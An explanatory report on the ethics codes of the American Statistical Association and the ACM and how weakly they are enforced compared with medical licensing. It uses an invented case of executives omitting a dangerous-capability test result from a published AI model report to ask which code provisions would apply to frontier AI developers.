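# Professional codes of conduct in statistics and computing, and whether their enforcement transfers to frontier AI developers

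## What makes a professional code enforceable

A professional code of conduct is a written set of standards that people in one occupation adopt for their own work. Medicine, law and engineering have such codes, as do statistics and computing, the two fields that supply most of the methods of artificial intelligence. The American Statistical Association (ASA) last revised its Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice in 2022, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which has about 100,000 members, its Code of Ethics in 2018. Both are professional bodies, organisations of practitioners that set standards for their members and may discipline them, but both enforce their codes weakly.

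A legislature creates a state regulator, such as a medical board, and gives it power over everyone who practices the profession. A professional body has power only over its members, and its most severe penalty is usually expulsion.

Some philosophers would say that this puts too much weight on the law. *Examining the Professional Codes of Design Organisations* (Buwert, 2017) summarises Michael Davis's account, in which a profession forms when people in one occupation organise voluntarily around a moral ideal that goes beyond what law and the market require. The group becomes a profession once it can hold its members to that shared convention, and it rejects those who break it. On this view, a doctor who wilfully harms a patient stops being a doctor in the eyes of other doctors, with or without a court order. Such rejection probably has some force in a small field where everyone knows everyone,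 but a rejected practitioner can keep seeing patients until someone with legal power intervenes.

### What codes are for

Mark Frankel, a specialist in professional ethics, traced codes to a tension between the professions' wish for autonomy and the public's demand for accountability. His *Professional codes* (1989) sorts them into three types. Aspirational codes declare ideals. Educational codes help practitioners understand and interpret situations at work. Regulatory codes set rules that someone can use to monitor conduct and punish breaches. Frankel treated the types as a continuum and expected most codes to mix them, so one code may contain both a statement about serving humanity and a conflict-of-interest rule that a committee could apply.

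Frankel also listed eight functions of a code, most of which need no penalties. A code can guide practitioners through hard choices, set public expectations, bind members together and raise the profession's reputation. It can support individuals whom a client or employer is pressing to cut corners. It can also entrench the profession's existing biases, a function Frankel did not welcome. Discipline matters most for the other two functions, deterring misconduct and settling disputes, though deterrence comes partly from the disapproval of colleagues.

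The International Statistical Institute's *ISI Declaration on Professional Ethics* (1985) is a very clear example of a code that its drafters never meant to enforce. The resolution adopting it described it as "guidance rather than regulation". The drafters thought that no declaration could impose one rigid set of rules on statisticians everywhere, and they declined to rank their principles for cases where they conflict. Roger Jowell, who chaired the committee, had argued in 1983 for an educational code over an aspirational or a regulatory one. It would be unfair to fault the declaration because nobody has lost a job for violating it. However, judging whether a code will constrain profitable behaviour requires looking at its regulatory parts and discounting the rest.

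Buwert compared the codes of fourteen design organisations and found that all of them covered confidentiality, but only eight contained a commitment to submit to disciplinary action.

Evidence from computing suggests that a code's ideals may not be enough on their own. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked some participants to consider the ACM code when making decisions, and found no effect compared with a control group. Participants faced no penalty for ignoring the code, so the result counts against codes as inspiration or teaching but does not show whether a code backed by penalties would change decisions.

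Licensed professions have the same difficulty. *Professional regulation*, from the Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), describes a 2025 ASWB meeting where Barb Whitenect of the Canadian Association of Social Workers presented her association's new code and called it aspirational. The session was based on a question from ASWB's lawyer, Dale Atkinson, about whether the code is enforceable. That depends partly on a code's wording and partly on what a body can take away from someone who ignores it.

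### Certification, protected titles and licences

Certification is a voluntary credential, and people without it may still do the work. For example, the National Institute for Automotive Service Excellence (ASE), a non-profit organisation that the car industry founded in 1972, tests and certifies car mechanics in the United States. iATN, a mechanics' network, describes a programme of more than forty exams, with a retest every five years to stay certified. A mechanic who fails the retest loses the certification but may still work as a mechanic.

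Title protection reserves a job title by law for qualified people but leaves the work open to all. According to *Who can use the title architect*, from the Architects Registration Board (ARB), anyone in the United Kingdom may legally provide architectural services, but only the 42,000 or so people on ARB's register may call themselves architects. Someone who is struck off therefore loses the title but can still do the work, so the penalty matters to the extent that clients care about the title. ARB takes what it calls a common sense approach to computing titles and allows "software architect" and "systems architect".

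A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. For example, every American state requires barbers and hairstylists to hold one, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To get it, they typically have to graduate from a state-approved course and pass an exam.

A credential is in effect a licence if people cannot lawfully do the job without it, even if it is called a certificate. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot provide certain services in a nursing home without the certificate and so in effect holds a licence. Doctors often hold both a licence from a state medical board and a certificate from a specialty body. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) notes that specialty certification is not strictly necessary for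 a licence.

Licensing is the most restrictive of these arrangements, and states do not apply it to everything. The National Governors Association quotes Nebraska's rules, under which a licence is most appropriate where four things are true:

- the work could harm the public enough to justify restricting entry;
- practitioners are highly independent and nobody can supervise them closely;
- the state can define the work clearly enough to tell it apart from that of other regulated professions;
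- the work does not consist mainly of things that any member of the public may do.

The requirement of independence is important because a licence applies to one person and protects the public best when that person decides alone.

### Five conditions for enforcement

A regulator can take away a licence, but a code needs more than that to change what people do. The list below sets out the other conditions. It is this report's own way of analysing codes, and no court or regulator uses it as a test.

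1. The body has authority over the person.
2. The rule is specific enough for someone to break it.
3. Breaches come to light.
4. The sanction, meaning the penalty for the breach, costs the person something.
5. The person who bears the sanction controlled the decision.

Each condition can be met partly or fully, but if any one of them isn't met at all, the others do little good. Revoking or denying a doctor's licence is about as favourable a case for enforcement as exists. Gieger (2026) reported in *Vermont Board of Medical Practice bars anesthesiologist from holding medical license* that Vermont's medical board barred a doctor from holding a licence in December 2026, after an investigation found that the doctor had collected and shared photographs of patients under anaesthesia.

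A medical board's authority comes from the state, so a doctor cannot escape it by resigning from a professional society. The US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to require a medical licence in 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*. Boards can investigate complaints, hold hearings and suspend or revoke a licence, according to *About Physician Discipline* from the Federation of State Medical Boards. Moving to another state offers little escape, because the federation keeps a shared database and alerts a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of its licensees, though that board then decides whether to act.

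Each state's Medical Practice Act defines unprofessional conduct. FSMB's examples include fraud, a felony conviction, prescribing drugs without a legitimate reason and inadequate record keeping. Some of these are clear, while experts can disagree about others, such as failing to meet the accepted standard of care. Sampford and Breakey's *Ethics Codes* similarly contrasts codes that list a profession's values and virtues with codes that give detailed guidance on concrete situations. Sharing pictures of an unconscious patient breaches the patient's privacy however the rule is interpreted. If the only rule had been "act with integrity", the doctor could more easily have disputed what it covered.

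Breaches come to light in medicine because patients, colleagues, hospitals, government agencies and other boards can all report them. The North Carolina Medical Board opened a record 3,938 cases in 2025, or about six for every hundred of its 65,005 licensees, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. More than half alleged substandard care, which a patient or a colleague may well notice. Misconduct like that in Vermont may stay hidden until somebody else notices or talks, because a patient under anaesthesia cannot see a camera. The federation acknowledges that under-reporting is a problem, and some states legally require doctors to report colleagues who may endanger patients.

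Losing a licence is a serious sanction because a doctor cannot lawfully practise in a state without one. Doing so can be a crime, and under California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* the penalties include imprisonment and a fine of up to $10,000. But a board has to be willing to use its powers. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen ranked Georgia's medical board next to last in the country for serious disciplinary actions (Teegardin, 2026, *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation*). The low rate is unlikely to mean that Georgia has unusually good doctors, because Teegardin's newspaper had already investigated the board and found it lax.

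Last, the Vermont doctor controlled the decision. The doctor personally collected and shared the photographs, so barring the doctor from practice removed the source of the harm. Employed specialists often have less control. The International Statistical Institute's 1985 Declaration on Professional Ethics says that statisticians in government and business may come under pressure to withhold or delay findings, and that the employer or client may have the final say. It advises statisticians to settle in advance which matters they will control, because the worst trouble seems to come when nobody raises the question until the data are in. When the employer has the final say, penalizing the statistician does not affect the person who made the decision.

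### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba some months behind. Each employs software engineers, machine-learning researchers, statisticians, security experts, lawyers and other specialists. Many of them contribute to each model, and the company decides whether to release it.

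Lawyers at frontier AI developers need a licence to practise. Few of their colleagues need one for their work, or have to belong to the ASA, the ACM or any other society. BLS's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* reports that 6.4% of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations held a licence of some kind, compared with 59.8% in legal occupations and 71.3% of healthcare practitioners. Another 6.9% of the computing group had a certificate but no licence. This group covers everyone who works in computing, so the figures give only a rough idea of the staff of a few AI companies.

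Where medical discipline works, a board judges a decision made by one identifiable person who holds a licence. An AI company spreads its decisions over many people, most of whom have no licence to lose. Which of the five conditions hold for AI companies and the people who work in them?

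## What the ASA and ACM codes ask of people who build AI

A code's wording determines only one of the five conditions, which is whether the rule is specific enough that someone could break it. Wording is easier to judge against a case, so this section uses an invented example in which a test result is omitted.

Before releasing a new model, an AI company runs three tests to measure whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, and evade the controls its developers place on it. The company has set a threshold for each test, above which its own policy treats the model as dangerous. The model exceeds the threshold only on the biological-weapons test. A statistician analyses all three tests and writes them up. A research lead, who manages the statistician, assembles the report that the company will publish with the model. The executives then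 decide to leave out the biological-weapons result, the lead removes it, and the published report gives no sign that a third test took place. The statistician belongs to the ASA and the research lead to the ACM, but the executives belong to neither.

Most people would probably call the published report dishonest. It is harder to say who has broken a professional code, and which clause.

### The ASA guidelines

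The ASA was founded in 1839 but had no written code for more than a century. Hogan and Steffey (2014) give a timeline in *Professional Ethics for Statisticians*. An ASA committee first recommended a code in 1949. In 1952 the statistician William Freeman proposed an oath not to be a fraud who "selects figures to prove by chicanery a misnamed conclusion". A committee recommended standards in 1954, but the ASA deferred them in 1956 after a member survey found limited interest. The board approved a code in 1981, on a three-year trial.

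The first ASA code appeared in the 1980s, though some published accounts date it later. Hurwitz and Gardenier (2012), in *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice*, list an interim version in 1980, a trial version in 1983, a formal one in 1989 and a further edition in 1999. The International Statistical Institute cited the 1980 and 1983 texts in its own declaration of 1985. Probably the ASA's board approved the trial code in 1981 and its journal printed it two years later. Tractenberg, Cao and colleagues, in *First 5-yearly Revision of the ASA Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice*, date the first code to 1995. Tractenberg and Park (2023), in *How does international guidance for statistical practice align with the ASA Ethical Guidelines?*, give 1999 in one place and 1995 in another. They credit the 1995 date to Hogan and Steffey, whose timeline has no entry for that year. The 1999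 date is an understandable mistake, since the ASA's online archive of old guidelines starts there.

The current edition of the American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) has sixty items under eight principles, and an appendix of twelve more for organisations.

| Principle | Items | One duty that bears on building AI |
|---|---|---|
| A. Professional integrity and accountability | 12 | Resist pressure to interpret data selectively |
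| B. Integrity of data and methods | 7 | Plan how to check a model's performance over time |
| C. Responsibilities to stakeholders | 8 | Never use statistics to mislead people who fund, use or feel the effects of the work |
| D. Responsibilities to research subjects, data subjects and others directly affected | 11 | Know where data came from and what restrictions apply to it |
| E. Responsibilities to members of multidisciplinary teams | 4 | Put these guidelines first when another profession's conflict with them |
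| F. Responsibilities to fellow practitioners and the profession | 5 | Share data, methods and documentation where possible, so that others can reproduce results |
| G. Responsibilities of leaders, supervisors and mentors | 5 | Protect staff who follow the guidelines |
| H. Responsibilities regarding potential misconduct | 8 | Discourage retaliation against people who responsibly raise concerns |

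The ASA guidelines apply to everyone who engages in statistical practice, "regardless of job title, profession, level, or field of degree". They define statistical practice to include analysing and presenting data and also "model or algorithm development and deployment". Training a language model is model development, so on a plain reading most of the technical staff at an AI company are statistical practitioners, even if they don't call themselves statisticians.

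This breadth was deliberate. Tractenberg and colleagues, who drafted the revision in 2021, had heard that users found earlier versions too focused on academic work. They considered adding data science to the title, but instead defined statistical practice broadly so that the guidelines would cover a data scientist or a chemist who was doing statistics. The definition gives the ASA no power over such people. Even for members, the guidelines' stated purpose is only "to help statistical practitioners make decisions ethically". But by 2012, according to Hurwitz and Gardenier, the ASA required accredited statisticians to agree to abide by the guidelines.

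The rule that best fits the omitted test result is in the appendix and addresses people who manage statistical practitioners. Under this rule, it is contrary to the guidelines "to report or follow only those results that conform to expectations" without acknowledging competing findings and explaining the choice of what to report. A company can obey this rule without publishing everything. If the executives feared that details of the biological-weapons test would help someone misuse the model, they could have stated in the report that the model exceeded the threshold on a third test and that the company was withholding the details for security reasons. If they doubted the quality of the test, the report would need a similar sentence explaining those doubts.

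Individual practitioners have no equally direct rule. They must resist pressure to "selectively interpret data", which is not quite the same as selectively publishing it, and they must not use statistics to mislead. The 2022 text has nothing as plain as the instruction to "account for all data considered in a study" in Hogan and Steffey's condensed draft of the 1999 edition. The rule for employers is also looser now. Under the ASA's *1999 Ethical Guidelines*, they "must not pressure practitioners to produce a particular 'result'". In the 2022 appendix, organisations promote ethical practice by "not allowing organizational objectives or expectations to encourage unethical statistical practice".

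Principle H deals with misconduct, and much of it protects the accused. Practitioners should clarify the facts before alleging anything, recognise that honest error is not misconduct, and lodge complaints "discreetly and to the relevant institutional body". They should not publicly discredit a person who is under investigation. They should also avoid condoning misconduct and insist on a fair and transparent process. For an employee, the relevant body will often be part of the employer, and in the case of the omitted test result, the employer's executives made the decision.

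Tractenberg and Park expect the next revision in 2027, and the ASA's ethics committee asked members for suggestions in August 2025, according to Amstat News, the association's magazine. One useful change would be to copy the rule on selective reporting from the appendix into the principles for individuals.

### The ACM code

The ACM code's dates have also become muddled. The ACM's archive holds guidelines from 1966 and a Code of Professional Conduct from 1972, and the 1992 edition was only the first under the present title, *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*. Yet in early 2018 *ACM Code of Ethics*, a Communications of the ACM article by the task force that was rewriting the code, stated that the code "was initially written in 1992".

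Before 1992, the ACM code served mainly to monitor members' behaviour, as the task force explained in *Making a Positive Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM. From then on, it served mainly to educate them. In Frankel's classification, the ACM moved from a regulatory code towards an educational one. Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 edition, while the 2018 edition allows milder ones.

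The ACM's current code (2018) contains 25 principles in four sections on general ethics, professional responsibilities, leadership and compliance. When principles conflict, "the public good is the paramount consideration". Under the ASA guidelines, which have no equivalent rule, practitioners should prioritise scientific integrity and the guidelines themselves when interests conflict.

Some commenters on the drafts thought that phrases such as "the public good" were too vague to mean anything. The task force conceded that the term was very broad, but thought it the most practical choice for a worldwide code. The alternatives were to single out particular societies, try to list them all, or drop the idea. But the critics had a point, because the company in the example could claim that hiding the biological-weapons result served the public good by keeping a useful fact from terrorists, and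 nothing in the phrase would rule that out.

Another complaint was about the verbs in the third draft, which used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. The task force replied that principles sometimes conflict, and a professional who "must" obey two incompatible principles violates the code whatever they do. That is a good argument for using "should" in a guide to hard decisions, but a weaker one for using it in a disciplinary rule, because anyone accused of a breach can answer that another principle took priority.

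The ACM code addresses machine learning in Principle 2.5, on evaluating computer systems. It calls for extraordinary care "to identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning systems". If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently as people use the system, or else "it should not be deployed". The principle ends with one of the code's rare uses of "must": "Any issues that might result in major risk must be reported to appropriate parties." The third draft used "must" three times, but not in this sentence, so the drafters chose the stronger word here in the last few months of drafting. The code doesn't specify who has to report or who the appropriate parties are.

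Principle 1.2 of the ACM code, on avoiding harm, obliges computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could prove harmful. It defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". When leaders ignore such a report, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. But the principle also warns that "capricious or misguided" reporting can itself do harm, and that professionals should assess the situation carefully first.

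Under the ACM code, leaders have extra duties, and a leader is anyone in an organisation who has influence or managerial responsibilities. Leaders should make the public good central to all computing work, adopt policies that reflect the code, and respond when someone violates those policies. Designing or carrying out a process that deliberately or negligently violates the code is "ethically unacceptable".

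The ACM code is strictest about dishonesty. "Making deliberately false or misleading claims" and falsifying data "are violations of the Code", without the qualifier "should". Members must commit to ethical conduct as a condition of joining, and the last principle is to treat violations as inconsistent with membership. But members who notice a breach are told only that they "should consider" reporting it to the ACM.

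### Who breaks which rule

The research lead is the member who bears the most responsibility. Principle 2.5 gives computing professionals a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations" to several audiences, including the public, and an evaluation that omits its worst result is not objective. Under Principle 1.3, the lead should also tell the appropriate parties about "all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems", which certainly include a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

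The lead could argue that the report contains no false claim, since both published results are true. Whether it is misleading depends partly on how it describes those results. A table headed "selected results" misleads less than one headed "results of our dangerous-capability tests". The lead could also argue that the executives were the appropriate parties and already knew about the risk. That is a fair answer to the duty to report risks internally, but it doesn't excuse giving the public a lopsided evaluation.

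Confidentiality is a better argument for the lead. Under Principle 1.7, computing professionals should protect trade secrets and research data unless the information is evidence that someone has violated the law, an organisation's rules or the code. Even then, they should disclose it only "to appropriate authorities". If the company's own policy promised to publish all threshold results, the exception would clearly apply. Without such a promise, the lead would first have to show that the omission broke the code. But Principle 1.7 did not require the lead to remove the result, and I expect an ethics committee would find a breach without much trouble.

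The statistician's position is less clear. In the example, the statistician wrote up all three results and somebody else cut one. Had the statistician prepared the shortened table knowing its purpose, that would have been using statistics to mislead stakeholders, which Principle C forbids "regardless of personal or institutional interests or external pressures". The remaining duties concern other people's conduct, and each is loosely worded. Principle A calls for "appropriate action" when others deviate from the guidelines, and a private objection to the research lead might be enough. Principle C favours presenting relevant findings to the public "when possible", but also tells the practitioner to safeguard the employer's privileged information. Principle B asks practitioners to correct substantive errors after publication, and people could argue about whether an omission is an error.

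One item in Principle E is too strict. Under it, the practitioner "ensures all communications regarding statistical practices are consistent with these guidelines". Read literally, this puts a statistician in breach whenever the company publishes something inconsistent with the guidelines, even though an employee cannot control what executives publish. A fair-minded committee would be unlikely to punish someone for that.

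The wording fits the executives best, because they oversee statistical practitioners and the ASA's rule on selective reporting describes almost exactly what they did. The ASA's guidelines also call it unprofessional "to exploit gaps in the guidelines", which answers the possible objection that the rule concerns results that "conform to expectations" and that the executives had expected the model to exceed the threshold. The ACM's code is meant to guide anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way", which would include the head of an AI company. But the executives have joined neither society, and the ACM's enforcement procedures cover only complaints against its members and members of its special interest groups.

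So the second condition holds for the omitted test result, at least for whoever decides what to publish. But the clearest rule applies to people outside the ASA's authority. This is also true of the research lead, who comes under the ASA's rule on selective reporting as the statistician's manager but is a member of the ACM, which has no explicit rule of that kind.

### How far the codes overlap

Rochelle Tractenberg of Georgetown University, who co-chaired the 2021 revision of the ASA guidelines, thinks the ASA and ACM codes already cover AI. Tractenberg (2024) reasons in *Ethical Statistical Practice and Ethical AI* that AI mostly arises where computing and statistics meet, so anyone who follows both fields' standards will create and use it ethically. Tractenberg compared the codes item by item and judged that only two elements of the ACM code had no counterpart in the ASA guidelines. Tractenberg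 and Park count three exceptions, two specific to computing and one about ACM membership.

Tractenberg also compared the ASA guidelines with a 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues, which had found eight common themes in 36 statements of AI principles, among them privacy, safety and security, and human control. The guidelines touched on all eight, but the ASA's short 2024 statement on ethical AI was organised around only accountability, transparency and fairness. Tractenberg objected that the statement linked to the guidelines without explaining that they already apply to AI, and that its brevity might lead statisticians to think there was not much to the subject. This criticism seems right, because the ASA had worked to include model development in its guidelines but then made little use of it.

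The larger claim, that following both codes is enough, is more doubtful. A grid of this kind shows whether two codes cover the same subject, but not how strongly they word a duty or what they put first when duties conflict. For instance, both codes cover honesty about results, but only the ASA code has a rule on selective reporting. The ACM code puts the public good above everything else, which the ASA code does not do. The ACM code also goes further on whether to release a system at all. The nearest ASA item is that practitioners should consider plans for a model's failure and retirement.

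Neither code gives a figure for how much danger is too much. The ACM code requires developers who deploy an unpredictable system to reassess it frequently, but a company could do so and still release something very risky. In the example, the threshold came from the company's own policy. Two conscientious developers could follow both codes and still disagree about whether to release the model.

The ASA guidelines, like the ACM code, mix actionable items with aspirational ones. Tractenberg and Park's description of the guidelines as "actionable - not aspirational" is therefore also too generous. When Tractenberg and colleagues explained the 2021 revision, they wrote that they had deliberately kept some aspirational items to inspire good practice and to help practitioners notice when a workplace lacked it. A complaint would have to rest on the more specific items.

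### Whether reading the code changes decisions

A code can influence people even if no one files a complaint, as long as they read it and act on it. The most direct evidence on the ACM code is an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which found no such influence. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Only 51 of the professionals had heard of the ACM, and 39 of those knew that it had a code of ethics.

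Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and gave them a short version of the 2018 text (a draft, in the students' case) and a link to the full one. Everyone then read the same eleven vignettes, each describing a dilemma, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seven came from questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange, about topics such as collecting user data, honesty towards customers and the responsibility to report a problem. The other four came from an earlier study of business students.

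The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any vignette. The researchers tracked how the students used the page containing the code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. On the vignette about responsibility to report, which is the closest to the omitted test result, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same option, against 59% of those who did not. Among students the figures were 79% and 68%. Those gaps may well be due to chance, but with around fifty professionals in each group, a rough calculation suggests that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. When the choice was between copying source code to a personal drive and staying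 late at work, 59 of the 63 students across both groups chose to stay late.

The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general reminder to behave well. This is a harder test than comparing the text with no reminder. The experiment also recorded only what participants said they would do. Developers answering a survey have no manager waiting for the report and no salary at stake, so their real decisions could be worse.

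Research on codes in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues had adapted the design of one of those two, a study of business students, for their experiment. No one appears to have repeated that experiment since, though a larger sample could settle whether the small differences were real. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that he still considered a robust and up-to-date code "an admirable thing", but that the profession now had to find out what else would promote ethical behaviour.

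Participants in the study read a vignette and said whether they would write software to cheat a test, as Volkswagen had done to make its diesel cars pass emissions inspections. None of the nineteen students who later mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to write the software, while some of the other students had. This hints that learning about scandals improves conduct but does not prove it, because students who follow the news may simply be more careful people. Some Volkswagen engineers did object to the software, but they went to management and not to the authorities.

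## How the two societies handle complaints and penalties

If reading a code does little to change people's decisions, its effect depends largely on the penalties for breaking it. The ASA can do very little to people who break its code unless they hold one of its voluntary credentials. The ACM has a detailed complaints procedure that can end in expulsion, but it investigates only a few cases a year. It is far more active against plagiarism and other misconduct in its own journals and conferences, where it has leverage over people who want to publish.

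### The ASA's ethics committee and credentials

The Committee on Professional Ethics of the American Statistical Association (ASA) has nine members, and the president-elect appoints three of them each year. The committee maintains the Ethical Guidelines, runs educational programmes and keeps in contact with other societies. The ASA gives it no authority "to act on, rule on, or arbitrate ethical matters", so a statistician who reports a colleague to it will not get a ruling.

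This limit is old. According to the American Statistical Association's 2011 page *Committee on Professional Ethics*, the committee began in 1977 as a temporary group working on a code of conduct and became permanent in 1986. Its charge, which the board had last reviewed in 2002, already contained the same sentence. The ASA has since rewritten the guidelines but has not given the committee any power to apply them.

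The American Statistical Association (ASA) can withdraw a credential. It accredits statisticians, and in 2026 it began to certify data scientists. Its *Guidelines for Voluntary Professional Data Science Certification* (2026) require two years' experience for a Data Science Professional and five for an Advanced Data Science Professional. Applicants submit a portfolio of their education and work for other professionals to review, and there is no exam. Holders must also remain ASA members, according to Stattr@k's *ASA Launches Voluntary Data Science Certification Program*.

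The American Statistical Association's *Disciplinary Matters*, a chapter of the certification rules, gives three grounds for revoking a certificate:

- failing to comply with the terms of ASA membership;
- wilfully acting against the interests of the ASA or the data science profession;
- supplying incorrect information in an application or renewal.

A breach of the Ethical Guidelines counts as one way of acting against the profession's interests. A data scientist who misled the public by accident would therefore not be penalized. Even when the act is deliberate, the stated test is damage to the profession and does not mention the public.

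When the ASA receives a formal complaint, it notifies the certificate holder, who can respond. The certification committee then investigates and may clear the person. If it does not, the ASA's board takes legal advice and decides whether to clear them, give them advice or a warning, or revoke the certificate for a set period. The board has 14 days to tell the person its decision, and the person then has 30 days to appeal to the board's executive committee. The executive committee's members presumably sit on the board too, so some of them would be reviewing their own decision.

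A person whose certification is revoked loses the certification fees and their place on the ASA's list of certified members. The ASA makes "no other public report", so an employer who checks the list cannot distinguish that person from the many data scientists who never applied. Outsiders also cannot count revocations, though there have probably been few or none because the programme began only in 2026. The severity of the penalty will depend on how many employers come to ask for the certificate.

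### How the ACM hears a complaint

The ACM, unlike the ASA, will judge any member. In August 2022 the ACM enforcement procedures worked as follows.

1. Someone files a form that identifies the parts of the code at issue and describes the facts, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ACM's ethics committee may accept a late complaint, or open a case without one.
2. The chair decides whether to pursue the complaint and has sole discretion to drop it. Either way, the accused member gets a copy.
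3. The chair, after consulting the ACM's chief executive, may offer the member a way to settle the matter. If the member accepts, the case ends there and mostly stays confidential.
4. Otherwise there is a preliminary inquiry. Staff or committee members interview people, read documents and consult experts who belong to the ACM. The ACM aims to finish this within six months.
5. The chair decides whether the member broke the code and recommends a penalty.
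6. A member who rejects the penalty gets a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body. The chair may instead offer a panel of three Council members, drawn at random.
7. A member who loses has 30 days to appeal to the ACM's president, whose decision is final.

The Council votes by secret ballot, first on whether the violation occurred and warrants action, and then on the penalty. The standard of proof is low, since the Council only has to think it more likely than not that the member broke the code. But each decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, whereas two votes are enough on a panel of three. Because absent members count toward the total, every absence helps the accused. If a council had twenty members and four were away, two dissenters could block a penalty.

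A contested case lasts at least ten months if the inquiry takes six months and the later stages use all the time the policy allows.

The chair and the chief executive may also decline any complaint. The policy specifically mentions disputes in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest" and matters already before a court or a government investigator. This discretion is sensible for a society that depends on volunteers and has no power to demand evidence. But the most serious misconduct is also the most likely to interest a court or a regulator, so the ACM may well leave those cases to others.

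The ACM's ethics committee had 21 members in June 2024, four of them from industry. Marty Wolf, who chaired the committee, reported in the *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* that members had held dozens of meetings about complaints in the preceding year, with no budget for that work. The ACM does pay for lawyers and outside investigators, and Wolf and four colleagues reported in *Communications of the ACM* (2023) that it had spent more than $125,000 on them across all its policies in the second half of 2022.

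According to Wolf's report, a revision of the enforcement policy was finished in March 2024. Subcommittees of the ethics committee now investigate and decide complaints, which suggests that the chair no longer rules alone and that the Council may have a smaller role. Appeals go to an Appeals Committee, which the ACM set up for violations of all its main policies. Members still have 30 days to appeal, but they must now offer new material or other substantive information that might change the result.

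The procedure may soon change again. In November 2024, the ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, announced a task force on policy violations because the processes differed between policies and some steps needed reform. The announcement appears in *SGB Meeting* (2024), the minutes of the board on which the leaders of the ACM's special interest groups sit.

### What the ACM can take away

Penalties for breaking the ACM code range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. The ACM can also suspend members, send them to counselling or community service, and ban them from its conferences, publications or volunteer posts. According to SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, an offender may also lose a senior grade of membership or be permanently barred from winning ACM awards.

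These penalties could seriously damage an academic career. They matter less to a software engineer in a company, who can do the job without ever joining the ACM. In ACM's *SIG Governing Board Meeting* (2023), Ioannidis described it as a problem that some people join only for the discounts. He also acknowledged that access to the ACM's publications used to be a major reason for joining, and that they were becoming free. The ACM planned to make all its research papers open to everyone from January 2026. An ordinary member therefore loses less by being expelled than they once did.

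To enforce its bans, the ACM keeps a database of people under sanction. Conference chairs, editors and other leaders are supposed to search it before appointing anyone, and the ACM also uses it to check authors and people who register for events. The person searching does not learn what the offence was or how long the ban lasts. Wolf and colleagues reported that in nearly a year of use the ACM had run close to 400,000 searches without finding anyone in a role they were banned from. They took this as good evidence that offenders comply voluntarily.

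That may be right, but the checks probably help. SIGCHI planned to warn invitees that it would search for their names if they accepted, and it expected banned people to decline. Ioannidis conceded in 2023 that some organisers did not know they should consult the ACM. But a few months later the ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, told the leaders of the special interest groups that people rarely violated their bans, according to ACM's *SIG Governing Board Meeting* (2024).

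The ACM seldom expels members for breaching its code. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, a former chair of the ethics committee, said the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "It didn't happen a lot". He said the aim under the 2018 code was to discuss the problem with people and help them repair any harm. Someone who made an honest mistake may learn more from such a conversation than from a suspension, but the conversation would do little to deter a company that profits from a breach.

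### Why the ACM is tougher on authors

The ACM receives 5–10 complaints a year under its code and investigates 2–5 of them, according to Wolf and colleagues' article in Communications of the ACM. A table in the article gives 5–10 as the number of investigations, probably by mistake, since the text gives that range for complaints. The ACM has about 100,000 members, so it receives at most one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. The North Carolina Medical Board opened cases at no less than 600 times that rate in 2025.

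The ACM receives more complaints under its other policies, including 10–15 a year about harassment at its events. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* gives figures on publishing offences for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2025.

| ACM policy | Whom it covers | Complaints a year | Investigations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Ethics | Members of the ACM and its special interest groups | 5–10 | 2–5 |
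| Policy against harassment | Anyone at an ACM event | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Publications policies | Anyone who writes, reviews or edits for the ACM | 13–82 | 5–76 |

The ACM received 376 complaints about publications over the nine years. It dismissed 95 without an investigation because they were out of scope or lacked evidence. It upheld 115 and rejected 68, and the remaining 98 were still open. Most of the open cases came from 2025, so the earlier years better show how complaints turn out. Of the 228 complaints received from 2017 to 2023, the ACM had upheld 89, or 39%.

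Wolf and colleagues gave a much higher figure for complaints about publications, about 100 a year, of which about 35 were actionable. But the yearly data show no more than 58 complaints in any year before their article, and an average of about 35 for 2018 to 2022. The larger number may have included informal reports that the ACM never logged as complaints. The article's printed table, which gives 20–30 investigations a year, fits the yearly data much better.

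Publishing penalties run from a warning, at Level I, to bans of several years at Level V. The ACM has described some of its cases without naming anyone:

- An author submitted nearly identical papers to an ACM conference and another organisation's journal, and got a one-year ban.
- A professor got a one-year ban for failing to supervise students who had used generative AI to produce a list of citations and had not checked that it was valid.
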